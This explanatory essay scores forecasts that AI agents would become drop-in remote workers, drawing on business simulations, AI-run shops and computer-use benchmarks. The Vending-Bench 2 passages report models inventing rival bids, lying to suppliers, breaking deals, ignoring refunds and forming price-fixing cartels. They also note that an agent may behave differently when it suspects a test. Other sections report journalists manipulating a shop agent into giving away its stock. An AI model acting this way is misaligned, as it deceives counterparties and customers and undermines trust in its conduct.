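# Forecasts of AI agents as drop-in remote workers and how they fared

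## What a drop-in remote worker is and how a forecast of one can be scored

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that a company would hire like an employee. It would get an account, a manager and a set of duties, learn the job as a new employee does, and need no more supervision than a person. With ordinary software, by contrast, the company has to configure it and train staff to use it. "Remote" limits the idea to work that people can do entirely through a computer, such as bookkeeping, programming, customer support or design.

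Between 2023 and 2026, heads of AI laboratories, professional forecasters, scenario writers and software companies predicted that such systems were close, and some named a year. These predictions matter for safety and policy because they affect how much time people think they have to prepare. A government has reason to rework unemployment insurance now if it expects AI to take over much office work within two years, but it can wait for better evidence if it expects that to take fifteen. Developers face a similar choice. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading AI companies have promised to base their safeguards on measured capabilities, so the safeguards can come late if a company misjudges the pace of progress.

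### Chatbot, agent, worker

A chatbot replies to a question, and the person who asked decides what to do with the reply. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. An agent asked to find a cheap flight will open several sites, compare fares and try another approach when a page fails to load. It relies on a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools and memory and runs a loop in which the model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. A person still usually picks the goal, provides the files and checks the result.

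The phrase "drop-in remote worker" is Leopold Aschenbrenner's, from *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Situational Awareness (2024). He describes an agent that goes through onboarding like a human hire, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and can go away for weeks to finish a large project alone. "Drop-in" adds the economic claim that such an agent could use the arrangements a firm already has for people, whereas fitting weaker systems into a firm takes a lot of tedious work on processes and infrastructure. If the firm has to break the job into pieces and assign someone to check each one, the system is a useful tool but not a drop-in worker.

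### What a remote job demands

Much of a remote bookkeeper's usefulness to a building firm comes from knowing its context, such as which supplier always invoices late, why the owner keeps two accounts, and what the tax adviser asked for last spring. Situational Awareness compares the 2023 model GPT-4 to a clever new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read any of the company's documents or met any of the team. Some evidence suggests that context saves a lot of time, at least in programming. Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing issues in their own organisation's code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

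The bookkeeper also has to decide what to do next without a complete brief, and drop it when something more urgent arrives. The work is done in ordinary software, with menus, pop-up windows and forms designed for people. It also involves dealing with other people, who give incomplete instructions, change their minds and have to be reminded to send receipts. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, contrasts this back-and-forth with three prominent tests of AI on office and freelance work. In all three, the agent gets one fixed prompt and returns one set of outputs for grading.

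A drop-in remote worker also has to stay reliable for months, which depends on how often it makes mistakes and whether it fixes them. If an agent does twenty small jobs a week and gets each one right 98% of the time, with errors occurring independently, it has about a 67% chance of a week without a mistake and less than a 1% chance of a twelve-week quarter without one. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, the chance of finishing the quarter with none left uncorrected rises to about 62%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors tend to cluster and human bookkeepers don't get through a quarter without mistakes either. But an agent that repairs its own mistakes needs far less supervision than one with the same first-try accuracy that doesn't.

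A list of demands like this will always be incomplete. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives an example from a staff member who helps prepare podcast interviews. If AI became better at writing the questions in advance, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the conversation. People often discover such bottlenecks only after the previous one is gone. The author concludes that anyone who forecasts when AI will do a whole job by predicting when it will do one task will probably set the date too early.

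### Peak ability and sustained competence

Peak ability is the best result an agent can reach on a bounded task under good conditions. Sustained competence is acceptable work across all of a job's duties over weeks or months, including noticing and repairing one's own mistakes. A worker can have the first without the second. For example, a bookkeeper might untangle a year of muddled accounts in an afternoon's trial, faster than anyone at the firm, but then miss two tax deadlines and pay a supplier twice without noticing, all within three months.

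Work psychologists draw a similar distinction between maximum performance, what people can do during a short test, and typical performance, what they do from day to day. In *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), Klehe and Anderson list three conditions for maximum performance: people know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the test is short enough for them to stay focused. They had 138 participants spend an hour and a half looking up prices in the online catalogues of two hardware retailers. Participants put in more effort under maximum conditions. Their knowledge and skill predicted results better than under typical conditions, while the direction and level of their effort predicted results less well. Pooled across studies, maximum and typical performance correlate at only about 0.42, so how well someone does on a short test is a loose guide to how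 well they work day to day.

The psychologists attribute the gap in people mainly to motivation, which need not be a factor for an AI agent. An agent's gap is more likely to come from missing context, unfamiliar conditions and variation between runs. The human research therefore supports drawing the distinction, but it can't be used to predict how wide the gap should be for AI.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures part of that gap directly. It divides reliability into consistency (whether the agent does the same thing each time), robustness (whether it copes when a tool fails or someone rewords the request), predictability (whether it can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety, in the narrow sense of how much damage its failures do. The paper treats all four as separate from raw capability, and its formula for consistency of outcome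 shows why. The score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. Two agents that each succeed in half of their attempts can therefore score very differently. An agent that always completes the same five tasks out of ten and always fails the other five scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0. An employer can give the first agent the five tasks it can do, but has to check everything the second produces.

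Consistency across repeated runs is still narrower than sustained competence. Researchers can measure it in an afternoon, but it doesn't cover whether the agent learns the job or remembers in June what a colleague agreed to in March.

### Levels and marks

People who argue about whether a forecast came true are often arguing about different things. Three levels need separate scores:

- Ability: can agents do the tasks?
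- Trust: do employers let agents hold the job?
- Effect: has output or employment changed?

Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. Agents may be able to do a task that no insurer or regulator will let them do alone. A company may give agents a job before they can do it well, and headcount may fall for reasons unrelated to AI. A forecast is scored only at the levels it covers. "Agents will be able to prepare a company's accounts by 2027" is about ability, so an unchanged number of accountants does not count against it.

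Each forecast gets one of four marks. It is met if what the forecaster described has happened, and partly met if a substantial part of it has, for instance in one occupation out of several. It is missed if the date has passed without the event, and not yet due if the date falls after early December 2026 and the event has not already happened. A forecast that gives only a year has until 31 December of that year. If the event happens late, the forecast is still missed, although a six-month delay and an indefinite one suggest different mistakes. Cautious forecasts are scored the same way, so a forecast that agents would not manage a task before 2030 is missed if they managed it in 2026.

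Above all, a forecast should be scored on its own wording, date and hedges. A company that promised an agent able to process refunds should not be marked wrong for failing to deliver a drop-in remote worker. If a forecaster promised a replacement for a whole job, agents that help with some of it are not enough to make the forecast correct.

### "Will", "could" and "10%"

Hedges are a bigger problem for scoring forecasts than dates are. "Agents will do this work in 2025" is clearly wrong if they haven't done it by the end of the year, but "We may see agents do this work in 2025" is compatible with either outcome, even though many listeners will have heard it as a prediction.

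Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, gave people the spread of battery lives for a laptop, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to write natural sentences about it. People wrote that the batteries will last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but can last 3.5. They used "can" for the top of the range, which few batteries reach, yet readers took it to mean something probable. Similarly, the claim that "agents can complete a week-long project" may be an accurate report of the best run out of many.

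People use and interpret the word "possible" in much the same way. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) reviews earlier experiments in which speakers used it for outcomes with a 5–10% chance, while listeners usually take it to mean about 50%. Some participants called a sea-level rise of 45 cm possible after seeing that it had a 10% frequency, then put its chance at 50% themselves. But when Juanchich and colleagues let people choose both the phrase and the number, only about 15% of statements named an extreme outcome, though people still overestimated the chances of whatever they had picked. So it would be a mistake to translate a chief executive's "may" into 5% or any other number.

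A workable rule is to score a forecast by whether the event happened, and to weight that score by how firmly the forecast was worded. A forecast that something "will" happen is an error if it doesn't. If the forecast said "may" or "could", a miss is only weak evidence of error, and a hit deserves correspondingly little credit, because the forecaster ruled out so little. The forecaster is still answerable for presenting the outcome as a real possibility.

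A forecast that states a probability can be scored numerically. The same Epoch AI article gives a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI will, at the first try, rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model well enough for the author to use in practice. The chance rises to 50% by late 2027. Each estimate has an event, a date and a test of success. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

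Forecasters minimize this penalty, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and announces p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. A single outcome is still very weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. We need many forecasts to judge whether someone's 10% estimates are reliable.

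### Three measures of agents' work

Claims about an agent's ability usually rest on one of three measures. These measures are easy to confuse, and the same agent can do well on one and very badly on another.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, fit the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)). Here t is the human time for a task, p is the agent's chance of success, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. The chance of success is therefore 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. For example, an agent that completed 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of two hours and, on the same curve, an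 80% horizon of about 25 minutes.

A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and an agent may finish one in minutes. METR, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, adds that two hours is how long the tasks would take a newcomer or freelance contractor, and that someone who knew the project would be quicker. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

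The omissions matter more when the measure is used to judge a would-be employee. One of the measure's main authors writes in a note for METR (2026) that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. The tests also involve no extended exchange with a person. The author accepts that even a three-year horizon would therefore not settle whether an agent could do someone's job without a manager's feedback.

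A rubric score is the share of listed requirements that a piece of work meets. A set of accounts that meets 18 of 20 requirements scores 90%, but the client will still send it back if one of the two failures is that the accounts do not balance.

The automation rate deals with that problem by judging each project as a whole. It is the share of projects on which human evaluators find an agent's finished work at least as good as a paid professional's. If 30 of 200 projects pass, the rate is 15%, and the unbalanced accounts don't count toward it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) chose this measure in *Remote Labor Index* after early trials showed that work, especially design work, could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards. Their evaluators ask whether a reasonable client would accept the result as the commissioned work.

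The index from Mazeika and colleagues is a demanding test of finished projects, which are what freelancers are paid for, but an employee's job includes more. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require interaction with other people and work whose results take time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent could therefore score 100% without ever having to ask a colleague to clarify the brief.

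## Suleyman's 2023 test of an AI that could run a business

In July 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, proposed a successor to the Turing test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, an article for MIT Technology Review. In the original test, a machine has to pass for human in a typed conversation. Suleyman's version would measure what an AI could get done. The AI would be told to "go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with "just a $100,000 investment".

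To pass, the AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics firms, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. A person could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. Suleyman thought systems such as GPT-4 could already outline a strategy and draft the advertising copy very well. He gave no latest date for the rest, writing only that "something like this could be as little as two years away".

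Suleyman made a firmer forecast in his book *The Coming Wave*, published in September 2023. The passage, quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, names Amazon as the marketplace. He thought an AI would pass the test within a year with a little human help, and "probably fully autonomously within three to five years". Counted from publication, the first deadline fell in September 2024 and the second falls between September 2026 and September 2028.

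His later statements were looser. In January 2024, according to *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*, a report from Davos, he said AI would be able to create and run its own business within five years. After he moved to Microsoft, he expected mostly autonomous models within two years but thought reliable ones would take two more model generations and up to 100 times more computing power, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed*.

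### AutoGPT and the missing pieces

Suleyman wrote at the height of enthusiasm for autonomous agents. The best known was AutoGPT, an open-source scaffold released in March 2023 that had GPT-4 break a user's goal into subtasks and work through them. It often repeated steps it had already finished, or kept researching and planning without producing anything, though to many people it looked like a small, self-contained company.

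Suleyman counted AutoGPT among the ingredients already in place, but he said it lacked reliable memory and hierarchical planning, which means fitting goals and subgoals into one process that leads to a single end. Both gaps turned out to matter a great deal, and the book's one-year forecast left very little time to close them.

### What a pass would show

The test is also a strange measure of a worker. Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail it too. Growing $100,000 tenfold in six months requires compound growth of about 47% a month, which no employer expects of a bookkeeper or a shop manager, so an agent could fail and still be a good employee. And if a thousand agents each got $100,000, one might pass because its product became a craze by luck, which would be little evidence of how capable the other 999 were.

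"Make $1 million" could also mean either sales or profit. Fortune (2023) described the task as turning the seed money into $1 million, which is far harder than selling $1 million of goods at a thin margin. The ambiguity hasn't mattered so far because none of the experiments below came close to $1 million in sales or profit.

### Vending-Bench: a simple business over a long time

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the first careful experiment along these lines, had AI models run a much more modest business, a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI safety. They wanted each step to be easy so that the experiment would test whether an agent could keep a business going.

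The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It searches the web for products, emails wholesalers, places orders and sets prices. A second AI system, standing in for a human helper, stocks the machine and collects the cash. Other software writes the suppliers' replies and calculates sales from price, season, weather and day of the week. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. One model reached 222 simulated days within that limit. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

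Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did it once, over five hours.

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 44% |
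| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was more than twice the person's result, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked daily sales of each product and worked out that weekends were busier, which the person never noticed. A single human run can't show how much people's results vary, but the participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt even if they repeated the task many times.

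Breakdowns usually began when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent acted that morning as if the goods had already arrived, though they might come later in the day. It tried to restock, got an error message and searched for an explanation, where a person would have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared that the business had failed and was closing, then treated the continuing $2 fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. After a similar mistake, o3-mini began describing its actions in text instead of using its tools, and did nothing useful for the last 1,300 or so messages.

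Backlund and Petersson concluded that a full memory could not entirely explain the agents' failures. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of their history, plus any notes they looked up. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after that window had filled, and across nine models the date the window filled and the date sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window. Many of the agents acted on false assumptions about the business even though they had the relevant facts available.

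### Newer models last the year

Andon Labs then made the simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the new version, in which the agent must last a full simulated year and deal with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

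Claude Opus 5 set a record in July 2026. It averaged $11,182 in a version of the test where several models run competing machines, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. That is about 18% of the estimate for a strong human strategy, but the comparison is rough because the estimate assumes no AI rivals. If Opus 5 began with the usual $500, it multiplied its money about 22 times in a year. This shouldn't be read as beating Suleyman's tenfold target, because $100,000 invested in a vending machine could not grow at the same rate as such a small stake.

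The winning methods would also have got a human manager into trouble. Opus 5 invented rival bids from suppliers, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Its competitors were hardly better. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

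Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, was more honest than its predecessor but earned less. Its developer, Anthropic, gave weak resistance to hostile agents as one reason. The model's honesty may not carry over to a real shop, since an agent that suspects it is in a simulation may act differently there. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, quotes the model avoiding collusion because it was "probably against the rules".

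Simulations of online retail, the setting Suleyman chose, appeared in 2026. *AutoVend* (2026), a test of vending businesses, lists several, including StoreBench and Merchant-Bench, which each simulate one online store, and E-Commerce Bench, which simulates up to four.

### Project Vend: a real shop in an office

Real customers posed problems that the first simulation lacked. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. Willison notes in *Project Vend* that it also had web search, a note-taking tool and a way to talk to customers over Slack. People did the physical work.

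Claudius started with about $1,000 and ended the month with a little under $800. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Staff also talked it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, it announced an end to the staff discount, then brought it back within days.

For the second phase, which it reported in December 2025, Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave the agent better stock records, a customer database and a web browser, and added a second agent as chief executive to keep it to its targets. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of this to procedure, especially requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive agent helped less, since it approved requests for lenient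 treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

A similar pair of agents did much worse in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where they started with $1,000, according to Futurism. Journalists set out to manipulate the shop and got it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and eventually its whole inventory, as PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts. An agent that copes with mostly friendly customers can fail within weeks when customers are less friendly, and adding a second agent with the same weakness offers little protection.

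According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025, with total sales of just over $14,000. The agents made the business decisions and could pay Andon's staff to restock or help with orders.

### Shops and cafés in 2026

In April 2026 the company came closer to Suleyman's conditions. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, opened it as Andon Market, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. The seed money matched Suleyman's figure, but this was a physical shop, and Luna didn't have to reach $1 million.

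Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, lists decisions Luna made without prior human approval, such as ordering tinned seafood and changing the rota. Luna took a broken checkout tool straight to the humans. Soon after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported scheduling errors and large unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

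The founders were right. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes an April visit to the store, which had no price tags and many candles. By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to reporting collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He ignored some of Luna's requests, including repeated ones to remove an electrical cover that Luna had mistaken for a loose coaster. He still called Luna a decent manager and liked its flexibility about time off.

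The clearest case of people stepping in came in August, after a worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon's staff told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after that, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the shop.

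An AI agent called Mona also managed a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the café's busy first two weeks. Over a longer period, it lost $6,000 under Google's Gemini, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, and Andon then switched to a GPT model. In September 2026, Andon opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to its agents. Andon's own shop was still losing money at the time.

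### Skill and persistence

These failures are of two kinds. Some are failures of skill, in which the agent can't identify what a good shopkeeper would do. Others are failures of persistence, in which it identifies the right action, and may even have written it down as a rule, but later forgets the rule, loses track of the goal or lets someone persuade it to break the rule.

Newer models have largely overcome the most dramatic failures to keep a business running, at least in simulation. Agents in early 2025 stopped selling partway through most runs, and some never recovered from one late delivery. Agents in 2026 could trade for a whole simulated year and finish with much more money than they started with.

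Forgetting is harder to judge. In a real shop, Luna lost track of its own attendance policy, which mattered only occasionally and which nothing prompted the agent to look up. The vending simulation is less likely to expose this problem because the agent has to deal with stock and cash nearly every day. Luna also runs on a weaker model than the 2026 record holder, so a newer one might do better.

Agents also can't yet be relied on to resist a bad deal. In 2025, journalists emptied the shop an agent ran in their newsroom, and Opus 4.8 still had trouble with hostile counterparts in May 2026. Opus 5 drove harder bargains and succeeded in deceiving others, but that doesn't show it could resist deception by a determined customer.

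The agents' lack of skill now accounts for much of the remaining gap. Luna has kept the shop open for months but filled it with things few people want. Some of the loss may come from San Francisco rent and wages, which an Amazon seller avoids, but those costs don't explain stock choices such as the candles. In the simulation, the best agents also keep trading to the end of the year but make only a fraction of what Andon Labs thinks a good strategy would earn.

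### How the forecast scores

Suleyman's dated claims were all about ability.

| Claim | Date | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| An AI passes with a few minor human interventions (book) | September 2024 | Missed |
| Something like this could be as little as two years away (article) | July 2025 at the earliest | Missed, with little weight |
| An AI probably passes fully autonomously (book) | September 2026 to September 2028 | Not yet due |
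| An AI can create and run its own business (Davos) | January 2029 | Not yet due |

The first forecast clearly missed. Five months after that deadline, Backlund and Petersson found that the best models they tested could not reliably keep a simulated vending machine stocked, let alone build a million-dollar business on Amazon. The article's forecast should be judged more leniently, because its "could" only ruled out an earlier date. The deadline for the autonomous version is still almost two years away. Agents can now do many parts of it, including finding suppliers, negotiating and hiring. The Davos claim, which sets no profit target, is closer to coming true.

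Suleyman didn't predict when an AI would be trusted to run a business, so there is no forecast to score on that point. He wanted a public conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone deployed such a system. Andon Labs went ahead with real money and real staff, but as an experiment, with its own people ready to step in.

Suleyman expected job losses to start to be felt once an AI passed the test. None of these shops has passed, so that prediction can't be judged yet either.

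## Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of an AI co-worker by 2027

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He expected something like a drop-in remote worker by the end of 2027, able to work on its own for weeks and deliver a finished project. By October 2025 he had a $1.5 billion hedge fund built on this thesis, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025).

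Aschenbrenner wrote that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He also made the bolder claim that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means systems that can automate basically every job a person could do remotely. He gave no probability for either claim.

### Counting powers of ten

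Aschenbrenner's argument starts from effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computation counts the same as using ten times the computing power. He measured its growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, raw computing power grew 3,000 to 10,000 times, or about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms added another 1 to 2 orders of magnitude. In his comparison, these gains took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.

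He then extended both trends to the end of 2027. Each had been adding about half an OOM a year, so together they would add 4 OOMs in four more years, a factor of 10,000. His best guess was nearer 5, a factor of 100,000. If algorithms added the 2 OOMs he expected, computing power would have to add 3, the top of the range he thought plausible. Another jump as big as the last one would then take models from the level of a high-school student to something like that of an expert.

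The school grades are only an analogy, but Aschenbrenner's prediction about GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, is easy to check. In mid-2024, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% on it, while specialists scored about 80%. He expected models to master it within a generation or two. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 96.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Progress on exam questions was about as fast as he expected.

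### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner knew that a model could do well on exams and still not be able to work as a co-worker. He thought trained models had abilities they couldn't yet use, just as a good mathematician would do badly if forced to give the first answer that came to mind. He called removing such limits "unhobbling", for example by giving a model tools, memory or time to think.

Aschenbrenner's best evidence came from METR's tests of agents, which were all built on the same GPT-4 base model. The base model completed 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released, which had further training, completed 20%, and better training, tools and scaffolding later raised that to nearly 40%. He also pointed to Devin, an AI software engineer, as an early sign of what was coming, though he said he didn't know how well it worked.

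If Aschenbrenner was right, an AI remote worker might need a base model only somewhat better than GPT-4. It would also need three things GPT-4 lacked: a way to use a computer, a way to learn about the company it worked for, and the ability to think for much longer.

### Using a computer

Aschenbrenner considered computer use the most straightforward of the three. ChatGPT in 2024 was like a person shut in a box whom you could only text. He expected models that handle both images and text to use a computer much as people do, working with email, shared documents and ordinary apps and joining video calls.

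AI agents were soon able to do short computer tasks about as well as people. OSWorld, the standard test, consists of desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes. DevStyler reports that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of a cleaned-up version, compared with 72.4% for people.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) replaced these with 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide, finding receipts in an inbox and charges in a bank account, and looking up the employee's details in an old report. A new email changes the claim partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. Two people separately completed each task before the lab accepted it.

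Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for the share of checkpoints the agent passes, while the strict score counts only tasks in which it passes all of them. Epoch AI charts the strict score, but AI companies usually advertise the partial one.

| Model | Partial score | Strict score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab, June 2026 version |
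| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI, August version, offline tasks only |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% | 44.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | – | Anthropic, version 2.1, offline tasks only |

The Opus 5 result is from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, and the Fable 5.2 result is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November 2026. These rows give only a rough idea of progress. The offline set has 82 of the 108 tasks in the August version, according to *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents. Astra's score rises to 79.5% in Anthropic's table for version 2.1, so Fable 5.2 leads Astra by about 10 points rather than 17. Scores also depend on the settings used. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists another Snorkel run in which Opus 5 fully completed only 31.4% of the tasks.

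Even so, scores improved a lot within a few months. But a partial score of 78% makes Opus 5 sound closer to a usable employee than it was. It completed 44.3% of tasks and earned about 60% of the credit on the rest ((77.7 − 44.3) ÷ (100 − 44.3)). A manager would have to check every task to find the ones done correctly, because fewer than half would be right and most of the others would look well advanced.

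Costs are also falling. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 for each task it fully completed. Simular, one of the organisations behind the test, reports that its own agent costs $15.70 per attempt and has a strict score of 28.25%, which comes to about $56 per completed task. Astra takes about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, less than half the median time for a person on the full set.

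Some mistakes do damage beyond the task. XLANG Lab describes an agent that published a software project with a secret access key still in one of its files. Another agent detected that only 398 MB of disk space was left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk.

Computer use is much closer to what Aschenbrenner described, and agents may well be good at it by the end of 2027. They now have less trouble with office software than with keeping track of the job. The tests also barely measure how well agents work with people, since only six of the 108 tasks were designed to require asking the user a question, and none is a video call.

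### Onboarding

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a new hire who arrived five minutes ago, but the same hire is quite useful after a month. He suggested giving the model similar background by putting the company's documents and message history in a very long context window (the text a model can take in at once). There was some evidence that this could work. Gemini 1.5 Pro had learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials in its context window, about as well as a person could from the same materials.

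Models have since become much better at finding things in long texts. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has to retrieve the right one of eight similar items from a long conversation. At lengths of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scores 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can also keep notes after its context window fills up and search what came before, though this was an experimental option at launch.

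Agents also make better use of their own notes. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play Slay the Spire, a card game, with and without files for recording what it learned. The files improved its results three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's.

These results show that an agent can find a fact when it has reason to look for it, but a person who spends a month at a company also learns when to look. Luna, the agent running the San Francisco shop, had its attendance policy in memory but didn't look it up when it mattered. XLANG Lab found a similar weakness in office tasks, where agents did worst when they had to infer something nobody had stated or keep track of many items as the facts changed. Models now have long context, as Aschenbrenner expected, but it has solved less of the onboarding problem than he hoped, and learning on the job remains unsolved.

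### Longer thinking

A chatbot in 2024 could think usefully for only a few hundred tokens. Aschenbrenner asked what would happen if it could think for millions, and converted tokens into human working time:

| Tokens a model can use well | Equivalent human work | Increase over ChatGPT in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | – |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 100 times |
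| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 1,000 times |
| Millions | Several months | 10,000 times |

He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. That comes to 240,000 tokens in a 2,400-minute working week, which is the basis for the fourth row.

He thought the gain could match that from a new generation of models. A 2021 study by Jones found that in the board game Hex, about 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play could make up for 1 OOM less in training. If language models followed the same pattern, the 4 OOMs between the top and bottom rows would be equivalent to about 3 OOMs of training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

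Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good results, might teach it to plan and correct its errors. This was one of his most accurate predictions. Later in 2024, AI companies began releasing "reasoning" models that had learned to think at length in much this way.

By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Fable 5 stayed focused across millions of tokens, the length in the bottom row of the table. According to Anthropic's own testing, Fable 5.2 can run loosely defined engineering work for days and direct more than a thousand subordinate agents. Software is a favourable case because an agent can run the program to see whether it works.

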